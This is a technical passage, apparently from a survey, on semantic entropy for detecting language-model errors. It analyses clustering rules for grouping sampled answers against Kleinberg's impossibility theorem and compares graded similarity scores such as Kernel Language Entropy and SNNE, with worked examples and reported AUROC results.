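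The method in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) specifies the number of groups in advance in this way. It collects yes-or-no verdicts from a language model, treats the errors as random, and recovers the groups by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the verdicts. Liu first assumes that the number of groups is known and proves that the resulting entropy converges to the right value as the number of texts grows. For practical use, Liu suggests estimating the number of groups by cross-validation, which checks how well each candidate number predicts verdicts left out of the fit. This removes the restriction on outputs, but the result then depends heavily on that estimate, because the number of meanings is a large part of what semantic entropy is meant to measure.

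**A relative threshold** links pairs whose distance is at most some fraction α of the largest distance in the sample. The threshold scales with the distances, so scale invariance holds. Richness also holds when there are at least three answers. Consistency fails, as the counterexample in *Kleinberg’s Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, an online explanation of the result, shows. If α is 0.5 and ten answers are all 0.4 apart, the threshold is 0.2, so every answer stands alone and the entropy is 2.303 nats, the maximum for ten answers. If two of the answers then become less alike, so that they are 0.8 apart, the threshold rises to 0.4. All the other pairs become linked, so the ten answers form a single group and the entropy falls to its minimum of 0.

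### Where the grouping rules in use fall

Like the other rules with a fixed threshold, the greedy rule satisfies richness and consistency but not scale invariance. This assumes that an answer joins the first group whose representative is at most r away, and that the order of the answers does not change. The rule can produce any grouping, for the same reason as single linkage. It is consistent because its decisions stay the same when distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow. An answer that was within r of its own representative still is, and any representative it failed to match earlier belongs to a different group, so it is at least as far away as before. Scale invariance fails because r is a fixed length.

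The greedy rule also lacks a fourth property, independence of order. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) state this property as a separate axiom in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, requiring that relabelling the items change only the labels in the groups. The theorem does not require giving up this property, and chain merging with the same threshold keeps it.

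| Grouping rule | Scale invariance | Richness | Consistency | Independence of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain merging, fixed threshold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy, match with first member, fixed threshold | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Greedy, match with every member, fixed threshold | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average linkage, fixed threshold | No | Yes | No | Except in ties |
| Single linkage, k groups | Yes | No | Yes | Except in ties |
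| k-medoids, k groups | Yes | No | No | Except in ties |
| Chain merging, relative threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Chain merging does best in the table among the rules with a fixed threshold, but the table is not an overall ranking, because none of the four properties limits how far meaning can drift along a chain. The greedy rule does limit this drift. With a cosine threshold of 0.75, no two members of a group can be more than about 83 degrees apart. A designer could reasonably accept some dependence on the order of the answers to get this limit.

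K-medoids picks k of the answers as centres and assigns each remaining answer to the nearest one. Kleinberg proved that a broad class of such methods, including k-means and k-median, lacks consistency. If the answers in part of a large group move much closer together, the best centres can change, which changes the groups.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* uses k-medoids but chooses the number of groups separately for each question, mainly with the Davies–Bouldin index, which is based on the ratio of the spread within groups to the distance between them. The index is scale-free, because multiplying all distances by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. It is undefined for a single group because it needs a distance between groups. The method therefore considers only groupings into at least two and fewer than n groups, except when all the embeddings coincide to within 10⁻⁸. Ten close paraphrases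 whose embeddings differ by more than this are split into at least two groups.

The method's test for loose groups does use an absolute length, a cap on the average distance between a group's members and its central answer. But the cap cannot join close groups, so it helps prevent false merges but not false splits. This probably did little harm in the method's own tests, because the prompts asked for brief answers and the program removed capitals and articles, so answers with the same meaning often became the same text. The score also weights groups by probability, so it can be low even with two groups. It had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.) The missing one-group case could matter much more with longer answers, where paraphrases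 rarely have the same wording.

### Why scale invariance is the one to give up

Suppose one model gives ten paraphrases of one answer, with every pair 0.01 apart, and another gives ten unrelated answers, with every pair 0.99 apart. Multiplying the first set of distances by 99 gives the second, so a scale-invariant rule must group both sets of answers the same way.

If the rule is also independent of order and all distances are equal, it must put all ten answers in one group or each answer in its own, because no other grouping treats them all the same. Both models score 0 in the first case and 2.303 nats in the second. A relative threshold with α below 1 gives both models 2.303 nats. Single linkage with k = 3 has to break ties by the order of the answers. If it links the earliest pairs first, it puts eight answers together and leaves two alone, so both models score 0.639 nats. This argument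 uses neither richness nor consistency, so it is more damaging for semantic entropy than the impossibility theorem itself. It also doesn't depend on unusual distances, since a space with enough dimensions can contain ten vectors that all form the same angle with one another.

Scale invariance is attractive when the unit is arbitrary, as with lengths that could be in metres or feet. But within one embedding model, a distance of 0.01 means roughly the same thing from one question to the next, and so does a distance of 0.99. A scale-invariant rule discards the absolute size of distances, which is information that semantic entropy depends on.

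Across embedding models, however, the unit is arbitrary, and a threshold that works for one may be useless for another. Text preparation matters too. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* embeds each answer together with its question, which presumably moves all the vectors closer together because the texts share most of their words. Its cap averaged 0.11 for answers from Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.23 for answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, although the embedding model was the same. These values suggest that no single threshold will work in every setting, but they came from a search for the best AUROC, so they do not show where meaning changes. The search also did not go below 0.10, and the values for Falcon lay between 0.10 and 0.15, so a wider search might have found a smaller one.

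Computing the threshold t from the distances in the sample does not solve the problem. If t doubles whenever all the distances double, the grouping is scale-invariant and cannot distinguish the ten paraphrases from the ten unrelated answers. If t does not scale this way, its formula contains some absolute number whose origin still has to be explained. Pooling distances from many questions leads to the same problem. A dataset on which the model always paraphrases itself and one on which it always guesses could differ only in scale, and the pooled threshold would then produce the same groupings for both.

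The missing number must therefore come from outside the distances, usually from people's judgements of which answers mean the same. A program could also add reference texts to each sample, such as a pair of known paraphrases and a pair of texts known to differ in meaning, and compare the other distances with the distances within these pairs. The same threshold could then be used with different embedding models, but someone would still have to know which reference pair matches in meaning and which doesn't.

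### Yes-or-no judges and missing comparisons

The theorem covers rules that accept every possible distance function, but Kleinberg pointed out that essentially the same proof works for distances between points in ordinary Euclidean space. The contradiction therefore doesn't depend on strange inputs that embeddings never produce. Kłopotek and Kłopotek showed that if a rule has consistency, one can pack each group into a small ball and move the balls far apart without changing the output, so any grouping that the rule can produce also occurs with Euclidean distances. The three levels in the proof could easily occur among sampled answers, as paraphrases of one date, different dates in the same year, and dates in different years.

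Restricting the judge to yes or no makes more difference, because Kleinberg's proof needs three levels of distance and a change of scale. An entailment classifier that outputs only verdicts supplies two values, "same" and "different", which cannot be rescaled. If the verdicts also form an equivalence relation, which Liang and colleagues describe as the strongest assumption that a semantic method can make, they already determine the groups. The rule that returns those groups satisfies richness and consistency and does not depend on the order of the answers, and scale invariance imposes no constraint. Chain merging has the same properties even if the verdicts are intransitive. The difficulty in that case is that verdicts conflict, which Kleinberg's theorem does not address.

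The theorem therefore does not prove that the original entailment-based version of semantic entropy cannot work. But the judge still relies on an absolute scale, which comes from a classifier's training data on entailment or from the wording of a prompt. A classifier that turns an entailment probability into a yes or no also applies a threshold, even if nobody chose it with this use in mind.

A distance of zero can serve the same purpose. Kleinberg required different items to have a positive distance. If different wordings may be at distance zero, a rule that links exactly those pairs has all three properties, because zero is the only distance that multiplication leaves unchanged. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García (2018), in *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering*, note a possibility of this kind, although their printed rule links pairs at a positive distance. The printed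 rule would violate consistency, since shrinking a distance within a group to zero could break up the group. The corrected rule corresponds to an ideal judge that assigns zero to every pair of true paraphrases. Real embeddings seldom place paraphrases at exactly zero, so a program needs a tolerance, which is again an absolute threshold.

A rule that uses only the ratio of two distances does not avoid this problem. Kłopotek and Kłopotek construct such a rule for a different purpose. It groups the close pairs when exactly two distances occur, the smaller is less than half the larger, and closeness is transitive. Otherwise it behaves like k-means. The rule needs no unit, but it fails when all the answers match, which should give the lowest entropy, and when none match, which should give the highest. Only one distance occurs in each case, so the rule falls back on k-means.

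Programs may also compare only some of the pairs, as the greedy rule does. Strazzeri and Sánchez-García prove a version of the theorem for this case. They fix a graph, a network of items in which links mark the pairs that have a distance, and assume it is connected and has at least three items. They weaken richness to require only that the rule can produce every grouping in which each group is connected within the graph. No rule satisfies this weaker richness together with scale invariance and consistency.

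Three answers with only two comparisons, A with B and B with C, show why. The weaker richness requires that some distances produce the groups {A} and {B, C}, and that others separate all three. The first result is forced if B and C are close enough together and A and B are far enough apart. Multiplying both distances by a large enough number then forces the second. This is Kleinberg's argument with fewer pairs, and his theorem is the case in which the graph contains every pair. Leaving out comparisons therefore does not by itself avoid the conflict. The graph version does not quite cover the greedy rule, however, because it assumes a fixed graph and the greedy rule selects which pairs to compare as it goes.

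### Whether consistency is too strong

Many researchers would sooner give up consistency than scale invariance. Kuroda and colleagues call it arguably the most contentious of the three properties. Their reason is that the shrinking need not be even. One can take a single group and draw its members into two tight bunches that remain as far from each other as before. Someone looking at the result would probably see two groups, but a rule with consistency must still report one. (A nested hierarchy can show both levels at once, and so escapes the conflict.)

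Average linkage shows what happens when a rule responds to such bunches. Take four answers and a threshold of 0.40, with these distances:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 |
| A and D | 0.21 |
| B and C | 0.21 |
| C and D | 0.39 |
| A and C | 0.55 |
| B and D | 0.59 |

The rule joins A with B, then adds C at an average distance of 0.38 and D at 0.397. This puts all four answers in one group, with an entropy of 0. If the distances from A to D and from B to C shrink to 0.01, the rule joins those two pairs first. The average distance between the pairs is 0.4325, which is over the threshold, so the rule stops with two groups and an entropy of 0.693 nats. This violates consistency, because the only change was to bring members of one group closer together. However, two groups may well be the better description.

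Whether it is better depends on what a group is supposed to be. If a group is whatever stands out against its surroundings, the objection to consistency is convincing. Semantic entropy instead groups answers that mean the same thing. If two answers at a distance of 0.2 are close enough to count as having the same meaning, they remain close enough when other answers move nearer to each other. Consistency is therefore a sensible requirement when the absolute threshold is well chosen. When it is badly chosen, two tight bunches inside a group are useful evidence that answers with different meanings were merged, and a rule that satisfies consistency will not use that evidence.

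In *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior*, Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2018) point out that k-means, one of the most widely used clustering methods, lacks both richness and consistency. They conclude that the axioms are at fault. They replace consistency with a condition that allows only changes that move a group's members towards its centre, and k-means satisfies this condition.

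Strazzeri and Sánchez-García propose a weaker property, monotonic consistency, that is compatible with the other two. It permits shrinking and stretching only by a common formula, so pairs at the same distance within groups all shrink by the same amount, and a program can't tighten just one bunch. They prove compatibility by giving an explicit rule that satisfies all three properties. The answers have a fixed order, and each one points to its nearest neighbour if that neighbour is unique and comes later in the order. Answers connected by these pointers form a group.

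This resolves the formal conflict, but it does not help with the ten paraphrases. When all distances are equal, no answer has a unique nearest neighbour, so each answer forms its own group. The ten paraphrases therefore score 2.303 nats, the same as the ten unrelated answers.

Another relaxation fails in the opposite direction. Kleinberg considered letting the output change after distances are shrunk and stretched, so long as the new grouping refines the old one. A rule can satisfy this condition and scale invariance while still being able to produce every grouping except the one in which all answers stand alone. One such rule is single linkage with a threshold of α times the smallest distance in the sample, where α is at least 1. It always groups the closest pair together, however far apart the two answers are. If ten unrelated answers are all equally far apart, the rule links every pair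 and the entropy is 0.

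## Measures the theorem does not rule out: quality scores, hierarchies and graded similarity

Kleinberg's theorem applies only to rules that turn distances into a single grouping. A program could avoid the contradiction by rating a grouping it already has, returning a hierarchy of groups within groups, or computing an uncertainty score from the similarities without forming groups. All three approaches would still need an absolute number to define how close is close enough.

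### Rating a grouping instead of choosing one

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that the impossibility is largely an artefact of studying clustering rules. They study quality measures instead. A quality measure takes a grouping together with the distances and returns a number for how good the grouping is. The three properties then read as follows:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by one positive number does not change any grouping's rating.
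- **Consistency:** shrinking the distances within a grouping's groups and stretching those between them never makes that grouping's rating worse.
- **Richness:** for every grouping except two trivial ones, some distances make it the sole best-rated grouping. The trivial ones put all answers in one group or leave every answer alone.

These properties are compatible. One measure that has all three is Weakest Link, which Ackerman and Ben-David designed with single linkage in mind. To compute it, connect each pair of answers in the same group by a chain of answers from that group, choosing the chain whose longest link is shortest. Then

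Weakest Link = (longest link needed within any group) / (shortest distance between groups),

and lower values are better. For the four replies about the Eiffel Tower, with distances of 0.02 within a year and 0.2 between years, grouping by year gives 0.02/0.2 = 0.1.

Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, and reducing the top or increasing the bottom can only lower it. The measure also satisfies richness, because any desired non-trivial grouping gets the best score when all distances within its groups are 1 and all others are 10. That grouping then scores 0.1. Any other non-trivial grouping scores at least 1, because it either splits a desired group, which lowers the bottom of the ratio to 1, or only merges desired groups, which raises the top to 10.

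(The proof in the paper uses another measure, which compares each answer's distance to the nearest group centre with its distance to the second nearest. As printed, that measure lacks richness. With four answers, any choice of centres for the groups {A, B} and {C, D} also serves as centres for one of the other two ways of pairing the answers, so {A, B} and {C, D} can never be the sole winner. The theorem stands, because Weakest Link proves it.)

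The contradiction disappears because the new version of consistency allows a different grouping to become the best-rated. Suppose there are six replies, two wordings each of 1887, 1889 and 1925, with a distance of 0.08 between replies that give the same year and 0.2 between replies that give different years. Grouping by year rates 0.4 and joining 1887 with 1889 rates 1, where lower is better. If the 1925 replies move to a distance of 1.0 from the rest, grouping by year still rates 0.4, but the joined grouping improves to 0.2. The measure satisfies the new version of consistency, but a rule that always returned the best-rated grouping would violate Kleinberg's version here.

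Omitting the two trivial groupings is a serious problem for semantic entropy, because they are the ones with entropy 0 and ln n, but it is unavoidable. When all answers are in one group, every distance is within a group, so by consistency shrinking any of them cannot worsen the rating. By scale invariance, multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the rating, and a small enough number makes any set of distances smaller than any other. The single group's rating under any set of distances is therefore at least as good as under any other, so it is the same under all of them. The same argument with stretching shows that the rating of ten separate answers is constant too. Whichever of the two groupings has the better rating has it for every sample, so no such measure can prefer one group for ten paraphrases and ten groups for ten unrelated answers.

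Once the answers are grouped, semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups (or on the probabilities of the answers in them) and ignores the distances between answers, so it is not a quality measure in this sense. If it were used to rate groupings, it would trivially satisfy scale invariance and consistency, but it would fail richness, because changing the distances could never change which grouping rated best.

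Reporting a quality measure beside the entropy would still be useful. If a grouping has a Weakest Link value w below 1, single linkage produces that grouping for a range of thresholds, and the top of the range is 1/w times the bottom. Suppose two questions both give groups of 6, 3 and 1, and so an entropy of 0.898 nats. If w is 0.1 for the first question, the threshold could grow tenfold within its range before the entropy changed. If w is 0.9 for the second, a change of 11% could be enough, and the 0.898 may depend as much on the threshold as on the model. However, this is internal validation, so groups can get a good rating when they are tight and far apart only because some answers are long and others short.

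### Keeping the whole hierarchy

A hierarchy is a set of groups in which any two groups are either separate or nested. It always contains the group of all answers and each answer as its own group. Kuroda and colleagues adapt Kleinberg's properties to hierarchies of four or more items. Richness requires that for every grouping, some distances produce a hierarchy containing all its groups. Consistency requires that if a hierarchy contains all the groups of some grouping, it still contains them after distances within those groups shrink and distances between them grow, though new groups may also appear. Scale invariance and independence of order carry over directly.

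A hierarchy escapes Kleinberg's proof because it can contain both a grouping and a refinement of it. Kuroda and colleagues prove that uncountably many methods have all four properties. One family of them keeps a group when

(largest distance within the group) / (smallest distance from a member to an outsider) < η,

where the margin η is a number between 0 and 1, which may vary with the size of the group. Every choice of margins gives a different method, and that alone makes the number of methods uncountable. The two Eiffel Tower years, with a ratio of 0.1, survive any margin above 0.1.

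Among the familiar linkage rules, only single linkage qualifies, and only in a version that merges all tied groups at once. The usual version joins two groups at each step, so if three answers are equally far apart, only their order can decide which two it joins first. Complete linkage, average linkage, and the Ward, centroid and median rules each fail at least one property even when they merge ties together. The new result addresses Kleinberg's theorem more directly than an earlier one by Carlsson and Mémoli, who proved that single linkage is the only hierarchical method satisfying a different set of axioms. Arias-Castro and Coda (2024), in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering*, doubted that the earlier result answered Kleinberg, because its axioms do not closely mirror his.

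Some pairs of qualifying methods produce groups that overlap without nesting, so no hierarchy could include the results of both. But each qualifying method keeps every group whose ratio falls below some margin, which depends on the method. Any finite collection of methods therefore shares all groups with ratios below its smallest margin. Kuroda and colleagues call this shared part a backbone. No single margin works for all qualifying methods, but one does if the methods must also meet a requirement about ultrametrics. In an ultrametric, the two largest of the three distances among any three items are always equal, so the distances already describe a hierarchy. A method that must reproduce that hierarchy exactly must also keep, for any distances, every group with a ratio below 1. A program could report these groups as the ones that every method meeting this requirement keeps.

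Hierarchies still do not distinguish the ten paraphrases from the ten unrelated answers. As with single groupings, when all the distances within a sample are equal, a method that ignores the order of the answers has no basis for grouping some of them and not others. Both samples therefore produce the same hierarchy, in which the whole set splits directly into individual answers.

### Entropy at each level of the hierarchy

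To compute an entropy, a program also has to record the distance at which each merger happens and cut the hierarchy at some level. Suppose a model gives ten answers about when the Eiffel Tower was finished: four wordings of "March 1889", two of "May 1889", three of "1887" and one "1925". Single linkage joins wordings of the same date at a distance of 0.03, the March and May answers at 0.12, the 1889 and 1887 answers at 0.25, and the 1925 answer with the rest at 0.60.

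| Cut level | Group sizes | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | ten groups of 1 | 2.303 |
| 0.03 to 0.12 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 1.280 |
| 0.12 to 0.25 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 |
| 0.25 to 0.60 | 9, 1 | 0.325 |
| 0.60 and above | 10 | 0 |

Raising the cut never increases entropy, for the same reason that entropy over meanings never exceeds entropy over strings. The two months make up 0.6 of the answers, in a 2-to-1 split with an entropy of 0.637 nats. Joining them therefore removes 0.6 × 0.637 = 0.382 nats, the difference between the second and third rows.

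The whole table is more informative than any one row, because it separates uncertainty about the month from uncertainty about the year. But a program that has to decide whether to show an answer needs one number, and choosing a row means choosing a threshold. A common automatic rule picks the grouping that stays unchanged over the longest range of levels. That range is 0.25 to 0.60 if length is measured by difference, which gives a score of 0.325, and 0.03 to 0.12 if it is measured by ratio, which gives a score of 1.280. Neither measure selects the grouping by year, which is probably what the question asks for. Kuroda and colleagues point out that Kleinberg's theorem applies again as soon as a rule selects a cut, so no such rule can restore all three properties.

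Averaging the entropy over a range of levels would avoid picking a single level. For two answers and levels from 0 to R, the average is ln 2 × (distance/R) for any distance up to R. This average rises smoothly with the distance, but R is again an absolute length.

### Three scores that use graded similarity

Some methods skip grouping and compute a score from the similarities between all pairs of answers. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) illustrates the reason with a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. The judge's judgments of whether two answers match also may not be transitive.

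**The Laplacian eigenvalue score** is their continuous version of counting groups. Let aᵢⱼ be the judge's similarity for answers i and j, between 0 and 1, with 1 for an answer and itself. Average the two directions to get wᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)/2, collect these values in a matrix W, and let D be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Then

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), and score = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ),

where I is the identity matrix and the λₖ are the eigenvalues of L, the factors by which L stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves.

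If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the score equals the number of groups. For a group of m answers, every row sum is m, so the group's part of D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2) is a block with 1/m in every position. This block has one eigenvalue of 1 and m − 1 eigenvalues of 0. Subtracting it from the identity gives one eigenvalue of 0 and m − 1 eigenvalues of 1. The eigenvalue of 0 adds 1 to the score and the others add nothing, so each group contributes 1.

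The score also does not depend on the order of the answers when verdicts conflict. For the three Eiffel Tower answers, where "the late 1880s" matches both years but the years do not match each other, the score is 1.5, halfway between one group and two. For the vague answer with nine different years, it is 5 in every order, while the greedy rule forms either one group or nine. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, cited here as *Position* (2026), still treats the score as clustering because its small eigenvalues give an effective number of meanings. As a count, the score ignores how often each meaning occurs. Groups of 9 and 1 score 2, as do groups of 5 and 5, although their entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats.

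**Kernel Language Entropy** keeps the frequencies. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, put the similarities into a matrix K, called a kernel, whose diagonal entries add up to 1 and which has no negative eigenvalues. The score is

KLE = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are now the eigenvalues of K. Since they are non-negative and add up to 1, this is the ordinary entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. Semantic entropy is a special case. With n answers, put 1/n in every position that pairs two members of the same group and 0 everywhere else. A group of m answers then has a single non-zero eigenvalue, m/n, which is its share of the sample.

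Two answers with similarity s show how the score behaves between the extremes. The kernel has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 off it, so its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is the entropy of these eigenvalues, treated as probabilities. For s = 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is 0.325 nats.

**Semantic nearest neighbour entropy** comes from Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*. It borrows from methods that estimate entropy from the distance between each point and its nearest neighbour. The formula is

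SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ),

where f is any similarity function and τ sets how strongly the closest answers dominate the inner sum. If exp(f/τ) is 1/n within groups and 0 between them, the inner sum is the share of the answer's group, and the formula gives discrete semantic entropy. With ordinary similarities, the result is no longer the entropy of any distribution and can be negative.

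The next table compares the scores for two answers. The semantic entropy column uses a similarity threshold of 0.75, and the last column sets both τ and an answer's similarity to itself to 1.

| Similarity | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | Eigenvalue score | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.00 | −1.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.562 | 1.33 | −1.474 |
| 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.423 | 1.18 | −1.554 |
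| 0.8 | 0 | 0.325 | 1.11 | −1.598 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.693 |

Between similarities of 0.7 and 0.8, semantic entropy drops from its maximum to its minimum, while the other scores change only a little. Those scores are continuous, meaning that a small change in the similarities causes only a small change in the score, so they do not jump arbitrarily when a judge is slightly unsure.

Although the kernel entropy is continuous, small differences between paraphrases can still change it considerably, because it is steepest as the similarity approaches 1, which is where paraphrases lie. For ten answers whose pairwise similarities all equal s, the kernel has one eigenvalue of (1 + 9s)/10 and nine of (1 − s)/10. Ten paraphrases with similarities of 0.99 score 0.071 nats, and ten unrelated answers with similarities of 0.01 score 2.302, so the measure separates two samples that a scale-invariant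 rule cannot. But if the embedding model gives the same paraphrases similarities of 0.9, they score 0.500 nats, more than nine answers of "Canberra" and one of "Sydney" would under exact grouping. The score has no threshold, but interpreting it still requires knowing whether a similarity of 0.9 indicates the same meaning for that embedding model.

Users also don't always need partial credit. Nikitin and colleagues argue that if a model answers "Kolmogorov" in some samples and "Laplace" in others, its uncertainty should be lower than that of a model whose answers have less in common. That is reasonable if near misses are useful. But if the question has one right answer, a model split between two mathematicians is wrong just as often as one split between a mathematician and a painter. Graded scores also produce no groups, so a person has no list of meanings to check.

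### What replaces the threshold

The two-answer formula for the kernel entropy assumes that the similarities form a valid kernel, but a judge's outputs often don't. The table of verdicts for "1887", "the late 1880s" and "1889" has a negative eigenvalue, for which λ ln λ is undefined. Nikitin and colleagues therefore build a graph from the verdicts and compute a kernel from the graph. Each direction of a comparison adds 1 to the weight of a link if the classifier outputs "entailment", 0.5 if it outputs "neutral" and 0 if it outputs "contradiction". With L now meaning D − W, their heat kernel is e^(−tL), which describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others in time t. They then rescale the kernel so that every diagonal entry is 1/n.

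This kernel is always valid, but it requires choosing t and the three verdict weights. The Matérn kernel, (2ν/κ² I + L)^(−ν), is an alternative with two parameters, ν and κ, instead of t. A combined version mixes the heat kernel with the semantic entropy kernel in proportions α and 1 − α. To choose the settings without labelled data, Nikitin and colleagues plot the entropy of artificial graphs as they add links, and avoid values of t at which the entropy drops to zero almost immediately. They found that defaults chosen this way worked about as well as tuned settings.

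*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* by Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026) takes t = 0.3 from that work. At this setting, the heat-kernel score does not reach zero when all answers agree. Ten answers that all entail one another have links of weight 2, and the formulas give 0.153 nats. Two such answers give 0.541, not far below the maximum of 0.693 for two. If all ten answers are neutral towards one another, the score is 1.30, and it reaches 2.303 only if they all contradict one another. The nonzero minimum does not affect the ranking of questions with the same number of samples, but it makes scores from different sample sizes hard to compare.

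Sankalpana and colleagues replace the entailment classifier with embeddings, so each answer needs one pass through a model and each pair needs only arithmetic. The weight of a link is

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embedding vectors and the bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. They tried seven values of σ from 0.1 to 0.7. Across six models and five question sets, the average AUROC fell from 0.79 at 0.1 to 0.77 at 0.2 and 0.75 at 0.7. The best value was the smallest one they tried, so the optimum may lie lower still.

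That best value makes the score behave much like a threshold. If the vectors have length 1, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.37 at σ = 0.1, and a pair with a cosine of 0.95 gets 0.007, so nearly all the drop in weight happens within a narrow range of cosines. In this experiment, then, the graded measure did best when it was closest to a threshold, and the bandwidth determined which pairs counted as similar. Sankalpana and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to set the bandwidth.

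| Method | Choices it adds |
|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenvalue score | Source of the similarities (shared words, probability of entailment, or probability of no contradiction) |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Verdict weights; type of kernel; t, or κ and ν; α in the combined version |
| EGKE | Embedding model, σ and t |
| SNNE | Similarity function and τ |

The eigenvalue score has the fewest settings, but it still relies on the judge's probabilities as an absolute scale. SNNE is not sensitive to τ. When Nguyen and colleagues varied τ from 0.1 to 100, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.006. The similarity function matters more than τ, especially for longer texts.

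### Whether graded scores detect errors better

Early results favoured graded similarity. In 2024, Nikitin and colleagues compared methods on 60 combinations of model and question set, and the heat-kernel version did best overall. With Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

Later comparisons do not support this. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models on five question sets. For every model, the heat-kernel score and the eigenvalue score both had an average AUROC no higher than that of discrete semantic entropy. In the 30 settings of Sankalpana and colleagues, the averages work out to 0.766 for the heat kernel, 0.792 for semantic entropy and 0.793 for their own method. The last two are practically tied, and the tie depends on having chosen σ by its AUROC on the same models and question sets. All six of those models and all five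 question sets were also in the 2024 study, so newer models cannot explain the reversal. Different criteria for correctness may be part of the reason. Liang and colleagues warn that papers in this field often use different criteria for correctness and still compare their results. In the 2024 study, a language model judged whether answers were right, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference.

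SNNE has the best recent results. Its average AUROC was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than that of discrete semantic entropy for all six models, with the largest gains for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini, two newer models that tend to give longer answers. The advantage was greater for one-sentence summaries, where nearly every sample has its own meaning and discrete semantic entropy stays near ln n. For the summaries, Nguyen and colleagues used the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain outputs helps no more than discarding at random, and 1 if it removes the worst outputs first. SNNE scored 0.26 and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.14.

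These gains are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, they were obtained with ROUGE-L as the similarity function, which measures the overlap of word sequences rather than meaning, and most of the tests also relied on word overlap to label answers as correct. With an entailment classifier as the similarity function, SNNE's ratio for summaries fell to 0.22, about the same as the heat kernel's 0.21. Second, when τ is 100, the formula ranks questions almost exactly by the average word overlap among their answers. At that setting, SNNE reached 0.830 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.834 for Phi-3-mini, but a baseline described as average word overlap reached only 0.79 and 0.75. Differences in implementation may therefore account for some of the improvement.

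A graded score may also fail to estimate any definite quantity. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* leaves SNNE and Kernel Language Entropy off its list of explicit estimators of semantic entropy because neither estimates the entropy of a true distribution over meanings. When semantic entropy is computed from ten samples, a researcher can ask how far it falls below its true value because some meanings are unseen. The same question can't be asked of SNNE or Kernel Language Entropy because they have no agreed true value.

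The broadest recent comparison suggests that no score in this family is best for every task and model. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and several graded ones, on four tasks with three older open models. The tasks were short factual answers, long factual texts, answers that must stick to a supplied document, and questions about things that do not exist. The link between uncertainty and error was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed substantially between tasks and models. Some competitive scores also ranked the answers in nearly the same order, although they required very different amounts of computation.

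## How errors in judging equivalence change the entropy

An equivalence judge's errors affect the entropy only by changing the sizes of the groups. The effect of a given change in sizes is easy to calculate, but the effect of a given error rate is harder to predict because it depends on the grouping rule. A single wrong verdict may badly distort the entropy under one rule, while several may leave it unchanged under another.

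### The cost of one merge or split

The ten answers about Australia's capital form groups of 6, 3 and 1, with an entropy of 0.898 nats. If the judge treats Canberra and Sydney as the same answer, the groups become 9 and 1 and the entropy falls to 0.325. If the judge instead splits the six Canberra answers into two groups of three, the entropy rises by 0.416 to 1.314.

One formula covers both cases. When groups with shares a and b merge, the entropy falls by

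(a + b) × h(a/(a + b)), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

Here h(x) is the entropy of a two-way division with shares x and 1 − x. Splitting a group into parts with shares a and b raises the entropy by the same amount that merging them lowers it. Merging Canberra and Sydney lowers the entropy by 0.9 × h(2/3) = 0.573 nats.

| Error | Resulting group sizes | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Merge Canberra and Sydney | 9, 1 | −0.573 |
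| Merge Canberra and Melbourne | 7, 3 | −0.287 |
| Merge Sydney and Melbourne | 6, 4 | −0.225 |
| Split Canberra in half | 3, 3, 3, 1 | +0.416 |
| Split one answer off Canberra | 5, 1, 3, 1 | +0.270 |
| Move one Canberra answer to Sydney | 5, 4, 1 | +0.045 |
| Move one Sydney answer to Canberra | 7, 2, 1 | −0.096 |

An error changes the entropy most when the groups are large and equal in size. A single merge or split can change the entropy by at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which happens when two equal groups make up the whole sample. Moving an answer between groups has a small effect because it combines a split, which raises the entropy, with a merge, which lowers it. Taking one answer out of the Canberra group adds 0.270 nats and putting it with Sydney removes 0.225, a net increase of 0.045.

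### A bound on the total error

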